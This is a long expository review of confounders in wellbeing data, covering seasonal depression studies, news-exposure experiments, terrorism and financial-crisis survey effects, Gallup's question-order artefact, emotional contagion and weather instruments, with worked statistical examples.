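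*Covid and mental health in America* cites an analysis of insurance claims from over 150 million Americans and medical records for nearly all Swedes, which found strong seasonal variation in psychiatric disorders. Such records depend on who seeks help and what doctors diagnose, as well as on who is ill. Øverland and colleagues suggest that some family doctors may more readily attribute a patient's symptoms to depression.

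The people who answer a survey can also differ by season. *Seasonality of mood and affect in a large general population sample* (Winthorst, Bos and colleagues, 2020) used data from a Dutch website where anyone could test their mental health. An article in a national newspaper in April 2014 brought in a rush of visitors, and about two thirds of all participants answered in spring. The spring group had better mood, but it was also older, richer, better educated, and more often employed and in a relationship. The team adjusted for these differences, though they couldn't adjust for any they hadn't measured. Among 5,282 people, mood was still slightly better in spring, but only in those who scored high on neuroticism.

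The team found no significant seasonal difference among 503 people who answered twice, but this is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. The 218 people who answered once in spring and once in winter scored 0.8 points higher for positive feelings in spring, on a scale from 10 to 50. That is close to the 0.7-point difference between separate groups of people, though the 0.8-point estimate is less certain because its sample was smaller.

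### A small group in a large average

Traffanstedt and colleagues concede that a national survey could miss seasonal depression if it is very rare. The US National Comorbidity Survey, which used diagnostic interviews, suggests that it may be, since only 0.4% of its 8,098 participants had ever had major depression with a seasonal pattern.

A rough calculation shows how hard such a group would be to find. Suppose that 0.4% of people score 10 points higher in winter on the 24-point symptom scale and nobody else changes. The national average would rise by 0.04 points. If the telephone survey reached about 8,600 people in each season, and scores had a standard deviation of 4.5, the standard error of the difference between two seasons would be about 0.07 points, so the survey would probably miss the group. But if 3% of people were affected, as one earlier Dutch study estimated, the average would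 rise by 0.3 points and the survey should detect it. The American data are therefore good evidence that seasonal depression is not common, but poor evidence that it doesn't affect a small group.

Fried, Bylsma and Nesse, in *Is Seasonal Affective Disorder really just a “Folk Construct”?*, also object that the survey's scale counts sleeping too much and sleeping too little as the same symptom, and does the same with appetite. People with seasonal depression tend to sleep and eat more, so a total score can hide the changes that matter most. They also argue that one interview per person can't show how that person changes over the year, and they cite a review in which 19 of 20 studies that followed people forward in time found seasonal variation in mood.

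Their other argument, that light therapy works, is less convincing. One of the trials they cite tested bright light on people whose depression was not seasonal. If light helps them too, its success doesn't show that dark winters cause depression.

The dispute has continued over definitions. Young (2017) accused the sceptics of confusing seasonal depression with the milder "winter blues". The sceptics replied in *The Validity of Major Depression With Seasonal Pattern* that Young had changed the definition of the disorder.

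An average could also hide people who get worse at different times of year. Zhang, Folarin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing seasonal and weather effects on depression and physical activity*, followed 428 people with a history of depression in Britain, Spain and the Netherlands. Participants reported their symptoms by phone every two weeks and wore a wristband that counted their steps. Software sorted them into four groups by how their symptoms changed over a year. Symptoms hardly changed for 46.5% of people, but peaked in spring for 21.7%, in winter for 17.1% and in autumn for 14.7%.

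These groups may not be real types of people. The software groups people whose symptoms follow similar patterns, so it would find groups with different peaks even if everyone's symptoms rose and fell at random. A bereavement in April, for example, would look like spring depression. The researchers had only one year of data per person, so they could not check whether anyone's peak came back in the same season, and they call for studies over several years.

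### What memory adds

People seem to remember a bigger difference in mood between the seasons than they report at the time. Researchers interviewed 25 women every month for a year, then asked them to fill in the seasonal questionnaire. Depression peaked in winter in both sets of answers, but the gap between winter and summer was much larger in the women's recollections.

The questionnaire itself may lead people to see a seasonal pattern, because they have to say which months are worst. Expectations could also contribute, since a person who has heard of the winter blues can easily remember a bad January and forget a bad June. Winthorst and colleagues suggest that people with many negative feelings may blame the seasons for them, much as the students in Schwarz and Clore's experiment could blame the room.

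Scores on the Seasonal Pattern Assessment Questionnaire depend on when people fill it in, which suggests that it does not measure a stable trait. In *Responses to the Seasonal Pattern Assessment Questionnaire in Different Seasons*, 200 people in northern Norway answered every three months, and their average score was 8.8% higher in March than in September. *Evaluation of seasonal variations for the seasonal pattern assessment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covered 121 Taiwanese patients with mood disorders, who answered 3.7 times each on average. Forty-four met the criteria for seasonal affective disorder at least once, but half of them only once. Chang and colleagues still consider the questionnaire useful in any season, because the total scores were more stable than the diagnoses.

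People can even misremember whether their mental health got better or worse. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many British people said that theirs had got worse. *Depression, anxiety and PTSD symptoms before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* compares these reports with questionnaires the same people had filled in before and during the pandemic, which showed slight improvements in depression and anxiety.

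### Why the season is a hard confounder

Even a small seasonal change in mood can bias a model, because so much else changes at the same time. Winter brings short days, cold, Christmas, exams, flu and less exercise. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people whose depression hardly varied still walked most in summer and least in winter.

Bu and colleagues list daylight, weather, holidays and working patterns as possible influences, but it isn't clear which of these lowers mood. They expected day length to alter the course of mood over the day, and were surprised that it was the same in every season. One of the studies in Øverland's review found that new mothers in Ghana had more depressive symptoms in the dry season than in the rainy season. Ghana is close to the equator and its day length barely changes, so something other than daylight must explain that difference.

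A year of data contains only one winter, however many people answer. If that winter also brings an epidemic or a wave of redundancies, researchers can't separate its effects from those of winter. More years of data help separate the effects of winter from those of one-off events, but not from those of influences that return on the same dates every year.

Suppose that visits to a lake peak in mid-July and mood peaks in mid-August. Both follow a smooth yearly wave with no noise, and neither affects the other. If θ is the time of year as an angle, with 360° for the whole year, and φ is the delay between the peaks, then

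visits = cos θ

mood = cos(θ − φ)

Over a full year, each wave has a variance of ½ and their covariance is ½ cos φ, so their correlation is cos φ. One month is 30°, so the correlation is cos 30° = 0.87, and lake visits "explain" 75% of the variation in mood. With 365 daily records, the textbook t statistic is about 33. With ten years of records, the correlation is still 0.87, but the t statistic rises to about 105.

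The correlation depends only on the delay between the two peaks. It falls to 0.5 when they are two months apart and to zero at three months. At six months it is −1, so a harmless winter hobby would look like a perfect predictor of low mood. The order of events can't show whether visits affect mood, because visits rise a month before mood every year, just as they would if they caused it.

Noise in real data makes the problem much smaller for individuals than for averages, as it does with the weather. Suppose the season accounts for 1% of the variation in individuals' mood and 10% of the variation in their visits. The correlation is then √(0.01 × 0.1) × 0.87, or about 0.03. But in daily averages over 10,000 people who otherwise vary independently, the correlation rises to 0.86. A model trained on city or national averages is therefore much more exposed to this error than one trained on individuals.

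An analyst can give each calendar month its own baseline, as Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad did for rain. This removes most of the yearly cycle and leaves the variation from unusual months, such as a mild January. It works poorly for daylight, because a given place has the same day length on the same date every year. Researchers have to compare places at different latitudes to separate the effect of daylight from that of the time of year, but those places also differ in climate, culture and income.

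### Winter in text

Bu and colleagues cite research in which expressions of sadness on Twitter peaked in winter, and Øverland and colleagues cite a study in which more people searched for depression-related terms in winter. Øverland's team points out that the searches could reflect more illness or more talk about winter depression in the media and among friends. The two could also reinforce each other if people who read about winter depression start to interpret ordinary tiredness as depression. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu from searches, had similar difficulty distinguishing illness from the season.

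A model trained on text could learn what people believe about winter along with how they feel in it. Magazine articles about the winter blues, advertisements for light boxes and complaints about January all link winter with low mood, whether or not the writer feels worse than in June. If more than half of people think their mood is seasonal, but their reported symptoms change only slightly, a model that has learned the belief will predict too large a drop in mood in December. Developers could detect this error by comparing the model's predictions with dated answers from surveys that never mention the seasons.

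## Do news and public events change how people say they feel?

News can reach most of a country in an afternoon. Suppose a bomb in a city kills or injures some people and frightens others who live nearby. Millions more know of it only from the coverage, and some of them keep reading about it for days. If average mood falls that week, the cause could be the bombing itself, the coverage, or the time people spend following it. Any attempt to raise wellbeing scores by filtering people's news, including by an AI system trained to raise them, assumes that the coverage causes at least some of the harm.

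Surveys can't easily show whether reading the news itself lowers mood, because people choose how much news to follow. Anxious people may check the news more often, and a frightening event can make people both read more and feel worse. Either would link news reading with low mood even if reading did no harm.

### Deciding who sees the news

Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see. During the pandemic, researchers at the University of Essex showed some people two to four minutes of Covid news on social media and showed others nothing. Those who saw the news reported fewer positive feelings straight afterwards. Stories about acts of kindness during the pandemic did not have this effect, so the content seems to matter more than scrolling itself.

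Another team had people browse webpages with either negative or neutral text. Those who got the negative pages felt worse afterwards and, when they could browse freely, chose more negative pages than the others did. Low mood can therefore lead people to read bad news as well as result from it, so a correlation between mood and bad news in browsing records will probably overstate how much the reading affects mood.

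Two field experiments changed how much news people followed, and neither found an effect on wellbeing. In the United States, researchers assigned 457 of 803 people to avoid the news for a week, including in conversation. In Poland, they assigned 445 of 939 people to follow more news than usual for two weeks. Afterwards, neither group differed significantly from its control group in psychological wellbeing, which included anxiety and anger, or in physical wellbeing.

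The Americans who were supposed to avoid the news still visited news sites 3.9 times a day, compared with 5.2 times in the control group. The Poles with extra news made 5.5 visits a day, compared with 4.6 in their control group. Each experiment changed people's browsing by only about one visit a day, although the records did not cover phones or television. The Americans reported cutting back much more than this. The Poles did not report following any more news than their control group.

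The samples were also too small to detect a slight effect. In the American experiment, 378 people in the news-avoiding group and 288 in the control group completed the final survey. The margin of error for the difference between the groups was therefore about 0.15 standard deviations, and the Polish margin was only slightly smaller.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. Before the 2020 American election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and paid the rest to deactivate for only the first week. A parallel experiment did the same with 15,585 Instagram users. In the two weeks after the election, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt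 happy, depressed or anxious.

Staying off Facebook improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041, but this was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for testing many outcomes. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement is equivalent to about 3.8% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

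The experiment provides no evidence that political news was the cause. People more involved in politics did not benefit significantly more from deactivation, and Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that politics made up only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook that year. Participants spent about three quarters of the time they saved by deactivating Facebook on other apps, where they may have seen the same news.

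The control groups give a rough idea of how the election period affected people who stayed on the platforms. Their emotional state was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than in September or December. The election is the obvious explanation, but Covid cases were also rising that autumn.

The laboratory and field results can both be right, because they measure different things. In the laboratory experiments, people reported how they felt immediately after upsetting material, while in the field experiments they reported how they felt over a longer period in which they also worked, slept and saw friends. Suppose a grim story lowers someone's mood by 0.3 standard deviations for an hour, and they read one such story a day. An experimenter who asked them straight afterwards would measure the full 0.3. If they stopped reading these stories, their average mood over 16 waking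 hours would rise by 0.3/16, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Even the Facebook experiment, with a margin of error of about 0.03, probably couldn't detect a change that small.

People in field experiments who avoid the news can still hear about a major event from friends or colleagues. These experiments estimate what happens when one person changes their news habits and the people around them don't. They can't show how people would feel if nobody had heard about the event.

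### People who chose the news

Differences are much larger between people who chose to follow the news and people who did not. *The Hidden Toll of Social Media News* (Pal, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared about 165,000 users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. Roughly half had engaged with the platform's News feed by bookmarking it or by liking, sharing or commenting on its posts. Software scored the language of each user's own posts. After their first contact with the feed, the news users scored 51% higher than the others for language typical of depression, 36% higher for anxiety and 28% higher for stress, but 41% lower for loneliness.

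To make the two groups comparable, the team used a model to estimate how likely each user was to engage with the News feed, then compared users with similar estimates. The model used 520 characteristics from at least 30 days of earlier activity, including how often people posted, which phrases they used and how depressed or lonely their posts seemed. Comparing similar users in this way should remove most of the bias from lasting differences that show up in people's posts, such as a habit of writing gloomily.

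The comparison users had no first day of news, so the team gave them made-up dates with nearly the same distribution as the real ones. This accounts for one kind of shared shock, because an event that upset everyone on Bluesky equally would raise both groups' scores by about the same amount.

Matching can't remove differences that arise just as someone turns to the news. A person might open the feed because war has broken out in a country where they have relatives. The war would increase both their interest in the news and their distress, but their earlier posts might give no sign that they would react this way. A matched user without relatives there might hardly react, so comparing the two over the same dates would not solve the problem.

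A news user's date is also always a day when they did something on Bluesky, while a comparison user's made-up date is arbitrary and may fall in a quiet spell. After these dates, news users wrote 2.04 comments a day and comparison users wrote 0.28. Some of the sudden rise in activity that Pal and colleagues found could come from measuring news users from a day when they were already active.

The scores are hard to interpret. The software learned to recognise depression from posts in a Reddit forum about depression, and someone who discusses wars and redundancies may use similar words while feeling fine. Users who bookmarked more feeds scored higher for depression but used fewer negative words, which suggests that at least one of these measures reflects something other than mood.

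The team accepts that its design does not establish causality and that the scores are not clinical assessments. The Facebook and Instagram experiments give another reason for caution, because when Allcott and colleagues analysed their own data by standard non-experimental methods, the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This happened whether they compared different people or followed the same people over time. The Bluesky results are good evidence that engaging with news predicts bleaker language, but weak evidence that it causes distress.

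### Interviews just before and just after an event

Researchers can't assign people to experience a terrorist attack, but when one happens during a survey, they can compare people interviewed just before it with people interviewed just after. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández, in *Unexpected Event during Surveys Design*, review more than 40 studies of this kind and set out the assumptions the method requires.

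One assumption is that nothing else relevant changed between the two sets of interviews. For example, the 2016 attack in Nice took place during the Bastille Day celebrations, so a change in French people's answers could come from the attack or the holiday. Another assumption is that the date of a person's interview is unrelated to how they would have answered anyway. This fails if interviewers finish one region before moving on to the next, because the people they interview before and after the event will live in different places. The event should also come as a surprise, because people who expect it may change their answers early or put off their interviews.

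Even if these assumptions hold, the comparison measures the combined effect of the event and everything it sets off. After an attack, ministers make statements, opposition parties respond, and editors decide how much space to give the story. Muñoz and colleagues point out that another attack with a different aftermath might have a different effect.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 make it possible to partly separate the effect of an event from that of its coverage, because people in other countries learned about them almost entirely from the news. Metcalfe and colleagues used a British household survey that holds most of its interviews in September, and found that people who answered after the attacks reported lower wellbeing than those who answered before. Few of these people can have been in danger or lost someone they knew, so coverage and conversation probably account for most of the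 fall. *Beyond the headlines* (Pickard, Bove and Efthyvoulou, 2026) builds on this work.

*The Impact of Terrorism on Well-being* (2017) uses daily American data to study the bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013. The race takes place on a public holiday in Massachusetts, and people's moods may differ around that date every year, so the study uses the 2012 race as a comparison. Wellbeing fell sharply after the bombing, by as much as it would if annual unemployment rose by two percentage points. The fall was larger among women and in nearby states, and it lasted no more than a week.

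Comparing with the previous year's race can't remove the effects of anything else that was specific to 2013. Two days after the bombing, an explosion at a fertiliser plant in Texas killed 15 people and was also national news. The effect was larger in states near Boston, so the bombing is the more likely cause of most of the fall.

Single famous attacks may not be typical, so Pickard and colleagues studied all 97 terrorist attacks that killed or injured someone in Great Britain between 1992 and 2020. Their life satisfaction data cover 67 of these attacks and 53,510 people, whom interviewers visited about once a year. They compared each person's answers after attacks at different distances from that person's home.

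People who lived within 100 kilometres of an attack in the 30 days before their interview rated their life satisfaction 0.022 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 7, than people further away. That is about 0.015 standard deviations, or roughly twice the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in sunshine in the Australian weather study. Attacks more than 30 days before the interview had no significant effect. The team concludes that the effect fades within about a month, but the estimate for recent attacks is imprecise, and the difference between it and the estimate for older attacks could be due to chance.

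Mental distress rose after recent attacks only among people who already had poor mental health. The team measured distress with 12 questions about the past few weeks.

The team also checked for hidden differences between people living near attacks and those living farther away. Living close to an attack did not predict how satisfied people had been in the previous year's survey, before the attack. It also did not predict how well they said they were managing financially. Both results make it less likely that an unrelated local trend explains the fall in life satisfaction.

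These figures estimate the additional effect of living near an attack, which could include fear of another one, disruption to daily life and heavier local coverage. They do not measure the effect of national coverage. The statistical model gives each attack a separate baseline for each week after it, and these baselines absorb anything that affected the whole country equally. If an attack in London lowered everyone's life satisfaction by half a point, the study would not detect it.

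### The financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2008 lasted much longer than any of these events. Deaton (2011), in *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, followed its effects using Gallup's daily telephone poll of 1,000 American adults, which included the ladder question and questions about feelings on the previous day. After Deaton corrected for a problem with the questionnaire, average ladder scores fell sharply in the autumn of 2008 and stayed low into the spring of 2009. More people reported worry and stress.

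By the end of 2010, people's answers had largely recovered. The average ladder score was 6.99, against 7.07 in January 2008, although unemployment was about twice as high. Unemployed people scored about 0.8 points lower than people with full-time jobs, but the crisis put only about one person in twenty out of work. Deaton calculates that these job losses, together with a 5% fall in incomes, should have lowered the average by about 0.06 points, which is close to the actual drop.

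The same arithmetic helps in judging the Boston result. If two more people in every hundred lost their jobs, their own lower scores would reduce the average ladder score by only 0.016 points. The total effect could be larger if rising unemployment also worries people who still have jobs.

In the short run, ladder scores followed the stock market more closely than they followed jobs or pay. Their daily correlation with the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, was 0.46. Losses on shares can't fully explain this, because most Americans owned none. Satisfaction with living standards also fell about twice as much in households with incomes below $4,000 a month as in richer ones, though poorer households are less likely to own shares.

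Deaton suggests, crediting the economist Daniel McFadden with the idea, that share prices and people's answers were both responding to the same news about the future, which would make the news a confounder. Share prices would then help a model trained on these three years predict wellbeing, but a government that propped them up might do little for most people.

It is less clear whether the crisis made people's lives worse or mainly changed how they judged them. Deaton thinks the extra worry and stress were real, but suspects the ladder scores were too sensitive to the news to be a good guide to how people were faring.

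### The questions that came first

Before Deaton's correction, the Gallup data seemed to show that Americans had fully recovered by the spring of 2009, while unemployment was still rising. The largest change in the three years was a jump on 6 April 2009. Judging by the relationship between income and ladder scores across countries, a jump that large would have required national income per person to more than double. Deaton looked through that day's events and found an earthquake in Italy, an announcement about the American defence budget and a country music award. A careless before-and-after study could have attributed the jump to the earthquake.

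The real cause was a change in the questionnaire. Because 2008 was an election year, Gallup had begun every interview with political questions, such as how people planned to vote or whether they approved of the president, and had asked the ladder question straight after them. In January 2009, the company started asking only a random half of each night's sample the political questions, and it later added a question to draw people's attention back to their own lives.

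| Period | Questions before the ladder, first half of the sample | Questions before the ladder, second half | Gap in ladder scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to 5 January 2009 | Political questions | Political questions | No comparison possible |
| 6 January to 5 April 2009 | Political questions | None | About 0.6 points |
| 6 April to 17 August 2009 | Political questions, then satisfaction with personal life | None | Less than 0.1 points |
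| From 18 August 2009 | Approval of the president, then satisfaction with personal life | None | None detectable |

Gallup chose the halves at random and interviewed both on the same days, so no event in the news can explain the 0.6-point gap. The gap is about as large as the fall in the uncorrected scores during 2008. Deaton calculated that three quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by that much. Individual answers have a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, so the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations, or about twenty times the effect that Pickard and colleagues found for living near a recent attack.

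Adding a question about whether people were satisfied with their personal life removed most of the gap. This resembles the result of Schwarz and Clore's telephone survey, in which rain lowered students' ratings of their lives unless the interviewer mentioned it.

The political questions affected later answers too. About 16 questions after the ladder, people who had answered them were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living. They were also 1.7 points more likely to report a lot of stress on the previous day, and 0.6 points more likely to report anger. The political questions couldn't have made the previous day more stressful, so they must have changed what people remembered or how they described it. Reports of happiness, enjoyment and smiling did not change significantly.

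Question order can also produce an apparent reaction to a real event. On the day of Barack Obama's inauguration, uncorrected scores rose sharply among people who normally got political questions. That was the only day in those three months when Gallup asked no one political questions, and dropping them probably caused much of the rise.

The same problem can distort comparisons between groups. Deaton and Stone found that the political questions made older people look better off relative to younger ones.

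Gallup could not run the random comparison for 2008 because everyone it interviewed that year had answered political questions first. With Deaton's help, it instead estimated what ladder scores people would have given without those questions. It used people from 2009 who had not answered political questions to work out how ladder scores related to answers about living standards, then applied that relationship to the people interviewed in 2008. The adjustment raised the average ladder score for 2008 from 6.5 to 6.8, and the share of Americans whom Gallup classed as "thriving" from 45.1% to 48.9%.

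The correction is only half as large as the gap in early 2009. The political questions may have had less effect in 2008, or the correction may be too small because it relies on answers about living standards, which the political questions had also lowered. Deaton and Gallup both tried to allow for this, but the corrected scores for 2008 remain less certain than those for 2009.

A model trained on the uncorrected scores would treat the jump in April 2009 as a real improvement in people's lives. Anything that became more common that spring could then look beneficial. Day fixed effects would remove most of this error for later interviews, but not for those between January and April 2009, when people interviewed on the same day answered different questionnaires. Correcting those months would also require a record of which version each person answered.

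Deaton suggests that bad news may lower ladder scores in much the same way as the political questions. The Gallup experiment can't test this, because both halves of the sample saw the same headlines. A pollster could test it by asking a random half of respondents about their personal life before the ladder question, both in weeks with bad news and in weeks without it. If headlines work like political questions, the personal question should raise ladder scores more in the weeks with bad news.

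## How do shared shocks create false relationships between people, places and habits?

Sometimes a whole group of friends has a bad week. One friend's low mood may have affected the others, which researchers call emotional contagion. People also tend to befriend people like themselves (homophily), and similar people may have bad weeks for similar reasons. Or the same thing may have happened to all of them, such as a heatwave or job cuts at the firm where they work. Helping one person also helps their friends if mood is contagious, but not if the friends merely share an employer.

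### Friends in the same town

Much of the debate about contagion concerns the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed people in one Massachusetts town since 1948. According to Lee and Ogburn's *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019), Christakis and Fowler found that the study's tracking sheets recorded social ties. The pair used these records to reconstruct part of the town's social network and study whether obesity, smoking and happiness spread through it.

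A shared shock can look like contagion even when we know whose mood changed first. Suppose two friends have no effect on each other. Their town's weather accounts for 10% of the day-to-day variation in each friend's mood, and on average half of any unusual weather carries over to the next day. One friend's mood yesterday then predicts the other's mood today with a slope of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. With 10,000 such pairs, each in a different town, the t statistic would be about 5, which most analysts would take as clear evidence of influence.

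Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) proposed removing the effects of the shared environment by giving each community its own baseline, and tested this on acne and headache data from Add Health, an American survey of adolescents. Teenagers seemed to influence whether their friends had acne or headaches, which seems unlikely. After Cohen-Cole and Fletcher added a baseline for each school, the apparent influence shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant, according to *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?*. They also found that an analysis could suggest friends influence each other's height if it ignored how closely a person's height follows their own earlier height.

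These results are a good reason to distrust the standard methods, but they don't rule out that happiness is contagious. Nobody knows how much the teenagers in the survey actually influenced each other, so nobody can check whether the school baselines gave the right answer.

Ogburn thinks community baselines may work where communities have clear, known boundaries, but points out that researchers often don't know which communities matter or who belongs to them. In one of Ogburn's examples, two students move to the same neighbourhood, where fast food restaurants replace the gym and the grocery store. One gains weight quickly and the other gains weight months later, so the first seems to have influenced the second. A baseline for their college would not remove this error, because the change affected only their neighbourhood.

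A single baseline per town removes only lasting differences between towns. Weather changes daily, so fixing the example of the two friends would require a separate baseline for each town on each day. If moods do spread through a town within a day, these daily baselines would also remove some of that contagion.

Using community baselines also doesn't remove confounding from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Ogburn imagines two former runners who become friends because injuries recently forced both to give up running. Both gain weight, at different speeds. Controlling for their weights when they met doesn't remove the confounding, because the injuries had not yet had their full effect.

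### Rain in another city

Researchers can avoid the problem of shared environment if they find a shock that reaches a person's friends but not the person. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn and colleagues, 2014) used rain in other cities as an instrument, an outside source of variation that helps to estimate a causal effect. The instrument is valid only if rain in New York affects the posts of someone in Denver solely by changing the emotions that their New York friends express.

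The data covered English-speaking Facebook users in the 100 largest American cities over 1,180 days between 2009 and 2012. Software checked each post for positive and negative words, and the team calculated each city's daily share of posts with each kind of word. They gave every city and every day its own baseline. The main analysis used only days when a city was dry, so its own rain could not explain changes in its posts.

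The researchers first estimate how much people's posts change when it rains in their city. They then estimate how much the posts of people in dry cities change when it rains on their friends elsewhere. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives the effect of friends' posts on a person's own posts.

A rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19% and increased negative posts by 1.16%. Each additional positive post led to 1.75 more positive posts among the writer's friends (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.99), and each additional negative post led to 1.29 more negative ones (1.19 to 1.38). Coviello and colleagues summarise this as rain affecting one to two other people for every person it affects directly.

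These totals include a person's friends in the same city, although the team says the method can't measure contagion within a city. The effect between cities is smaller. The team estimates that a rainy day in New York adds about 1,500 negative posts there and about 700 by friends elsewhere.

The totals are hard to believe. Taken literally, the model implies that if it rained on all of a person's friends but not on the person, the person's positive posts would fall by about 1.75 × 1.19% = 2.1%, while rain in their own city would lower them by only 1.19%. An effect above 1 also implies a chain reaction. A hundred extra positive posts would lead to 175 more, then 306 more, and so on, unless the influence stopped after one step. Some of the contagion may be real, but the estimate is probably too high.

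### Other things that rain changes

Mellon's *Rain, rain, go away* reviewed 289 studies and found 194 variables that researchers had linked to weather. Rain could affect a study's outcome through any of these variables besides the one it examines. Mellon also estimated how large these other effects might be and found many large enough to overturn published results.

Some researchers have used rain as an instrument to estimate the effects of protests, and others have used it to estimate the effects of online news articles, which people read more when they are stuck indoors. Each estimate relies on the assumption that rain doesn't affect that study's outcome through the routes used in the others. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a blog post about an earlier version of Mellon's review, similarly argues that if dozens of trivial causes had large effects, those effects would interfere with one another,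 so it is hard to believe in one without doubting the rest.

According to Mellon's *It may be time to reconsider weather variables as instruments* (2022), a good instrument should have "a certain ridiculousness". Its link with the outcome should seem absurd until someone explains the one route that connects them. Mellon argues that weather fails this test because it affects so much of social life. Barrington-Leigh also rejected weather as an instrument for trust in neighbours, because cloud predicted life satisfaction even after controlling for trust, health and income. Cloud therefore could not be acting through trust alone.

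Many of Mellon's 194 variables are probably harmless to the Facebook study. Rain may keep New Yorkers from voting or change how long they work, but neither is likely to have much effect on someone in Denver. The study also relies on brief changes in the weather. Gaurav Sood, whose comments appear in *Piranhas in the rain*, considers such changes less suspect than droughts or changes in climate.

Some objections do apply. A weather system that brings rain to one city can also make a dry city nearby cloudy or humid, and Baylis and colleagues found that cloud and humidity made Facebook posts gloomier. Friends may also affect each other without passing on a mood. People kept indoors by rain in New York might share more bad news, or a storm there might cancel a flight that someone in Denver was about to take.

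How much this matters depends on how strongly rain affects the friends' own posts. If γ is the true effect of friends' posts, π the effect of rain on those posts, and δ the effect of the same rain on people in dry cities by any other route, then

estimate = γ + δ/π

Because π is only about 1.2%, even a small δ changes the estimate a lot. If other routes lowered positive posts in dry cities by 0.6%, they would account for 0.5 of the estimated 1.75.

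Coviello and colleagues checked two of these possibilities. Their estimates hardly changed when they controlled for how often people posted about the weather, so friends were not just discussing the rain. That check does not cover cancelled flights or bad news. They also tested whether future rain elsewhere predicted today's posts, and it didn't in any of their four models. Slow changes in the weather are therefore an unlikely explanation, because a wet month would also link today's posts to rain on later days. This second test is less helpful for ruling out anything that happens only on the day of the rain.

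### Rain and regional trends

Rain can also seem to affect an outcome when nothing connects the two. Suppose that life satisfaction is slowly rising in the west of a country and falling in the east, for economic reasons. Researchers survey 400 towns in two different years and compare the change in each town's life satisfaction with the change in rainfall on the survey day. Weather systems cover whole regions, so the second survey day could easily be wetter than the first in one half of the country and drier in the other. Rain will seem to lower life satisfaction if the second day is wetter in the east, and to raise it if the second day is wetter in the west. Because towns in the same half share both the economic trend and the change in weather, the 400 towns provide little more information than two independent observations would.

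*Spurious Weather Effects* (Lind, 2015) shows that regional patterns can badly mislead standard statistical tests. Lind simulated data in which rain had no effect on the outcome, but nearby places had similar rain and the outcome followed a regional trend. A test at the 5% level should find an effect in 5% of such simulations. With 10,000 places and two periods, it found one in up to 99%. Giving each place and each period its own baseline did not prevent this, because these baselines can't remove a trend that differs between regions.

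Adding more places made the problem worse, while adding more periods generally reduced it because each new period brings new weather. Even with nine places and 20 periods, the tests found an effect about half the time. The 99% figure isn't necessarily typical, because it depends on the strength of the trend relative to the random variation in the outcome.

Lind compared turnout in ten rounds of Norwegian municipal elections with rain on each day from 600 days before the election to 600 days after, leaving out the ten days on either side. Rain on most of these days can't have affected turnout, and half of them came after the vote. The test still found a statistically significant effect of rain on turnout for 70.8% of the days. Turnout had been falling faster in eastern Norway than in the country as a whole, and rain on almost any date differed between east and west.

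Lind's solution is to let the time trend vary smoothly with latitude and longitude. This brought the results for irrelevant days much closer to what chance would produce, though they still varied slightly too much. In the journal version, *Spurious weather effects* (2019), Lind adds that the usual corrections to standard errors do not solve the problem.

Rain on irrelevant days can also help researchers judge how uncertain an estimate is. *Randomization inference with rainfall data* applies this idea to American presidential elections, using 73 years of real rainfall patterns. The method keeps the election results and replaces election-day rain with rain from other dates. If the replacements often produce an effect as large as the original estimate, the original is weak evidence of a real effect.

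Lee and Ogburn describe the general problem. If separate coin tosses decide whether each of two lists of numbers rises or falls steadily, the lists will always be strongly correlated, even though they are unrelated. The correlation will be positive half the time and negative the other half. Confounding, by contrast, pushes the estimate in the same direction each time. Averaging over many independent countries or networks would therefore remove Lee and Ogburn's false correlations, but not those caused by a confounder.

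A false association can also arise in a social network if both a habit and mood are similar among friends. The Framingham participants made up nearly a quarter of the town's population, and many were relatives, yet researchers usually analysed them as if they were unconnected. Lee and Ogburn reanalysed several of these studies, including some on influence between friends. They found evidence that people's data were not independent, so some published associations may be false or less certain than they seem.

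The Facebook study could also have the problem Lind raised, since baselines for each city and day don't remove regional trends. But it covers 1,180 days of weather instead of ten elections, and a regional trend would probably have linked posts to future rain as well. Lind's objection therefore seems less serious than Mellon's for this study.

### How much information do 30,000 reports contain?

*When do protests affect policy?* (2017) discusses a study that used rain to estimate the effects of Tea Party rallies in the United States. It suggests that the study's 2,758 observations are equivalent to more like five or ten independent ones, because nearby places have similar weather.

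The loss is easier to calculate when people share a day instead of a region, because Ogburn's formula for the effective sample size then applies to each day. With m reports per day and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the formula divides the number of reports by the design effect, the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of an estimate:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a study collects 1,000 reports a day for 30 days, with a within-day correlation of 0.01, meaning that only 1% of the variation in answers comes from differences between days. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 = 10.99. For estimating the effect of something that is the same for everyone on a given day, such as national news, the 30,000 reports therefore contain about as much information as 30,000/10.99 ≈ 2,730 independent ones.

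An analyst who ignores the correlation will report standard errors that are too small by a factor of √10.99, or about 3.3. A reported t statistic of 5, which looks like overwhelming evidence, should be about 1.5.

| Reports per day | Total over 30 days | Design effect | Equivalent independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 1.99 | 1,508 |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 10.99 | 2,730 |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 100.99 | 2,971 |
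| 1,000,000 | 30,000,000 | 10,000.99 | 3,000 |

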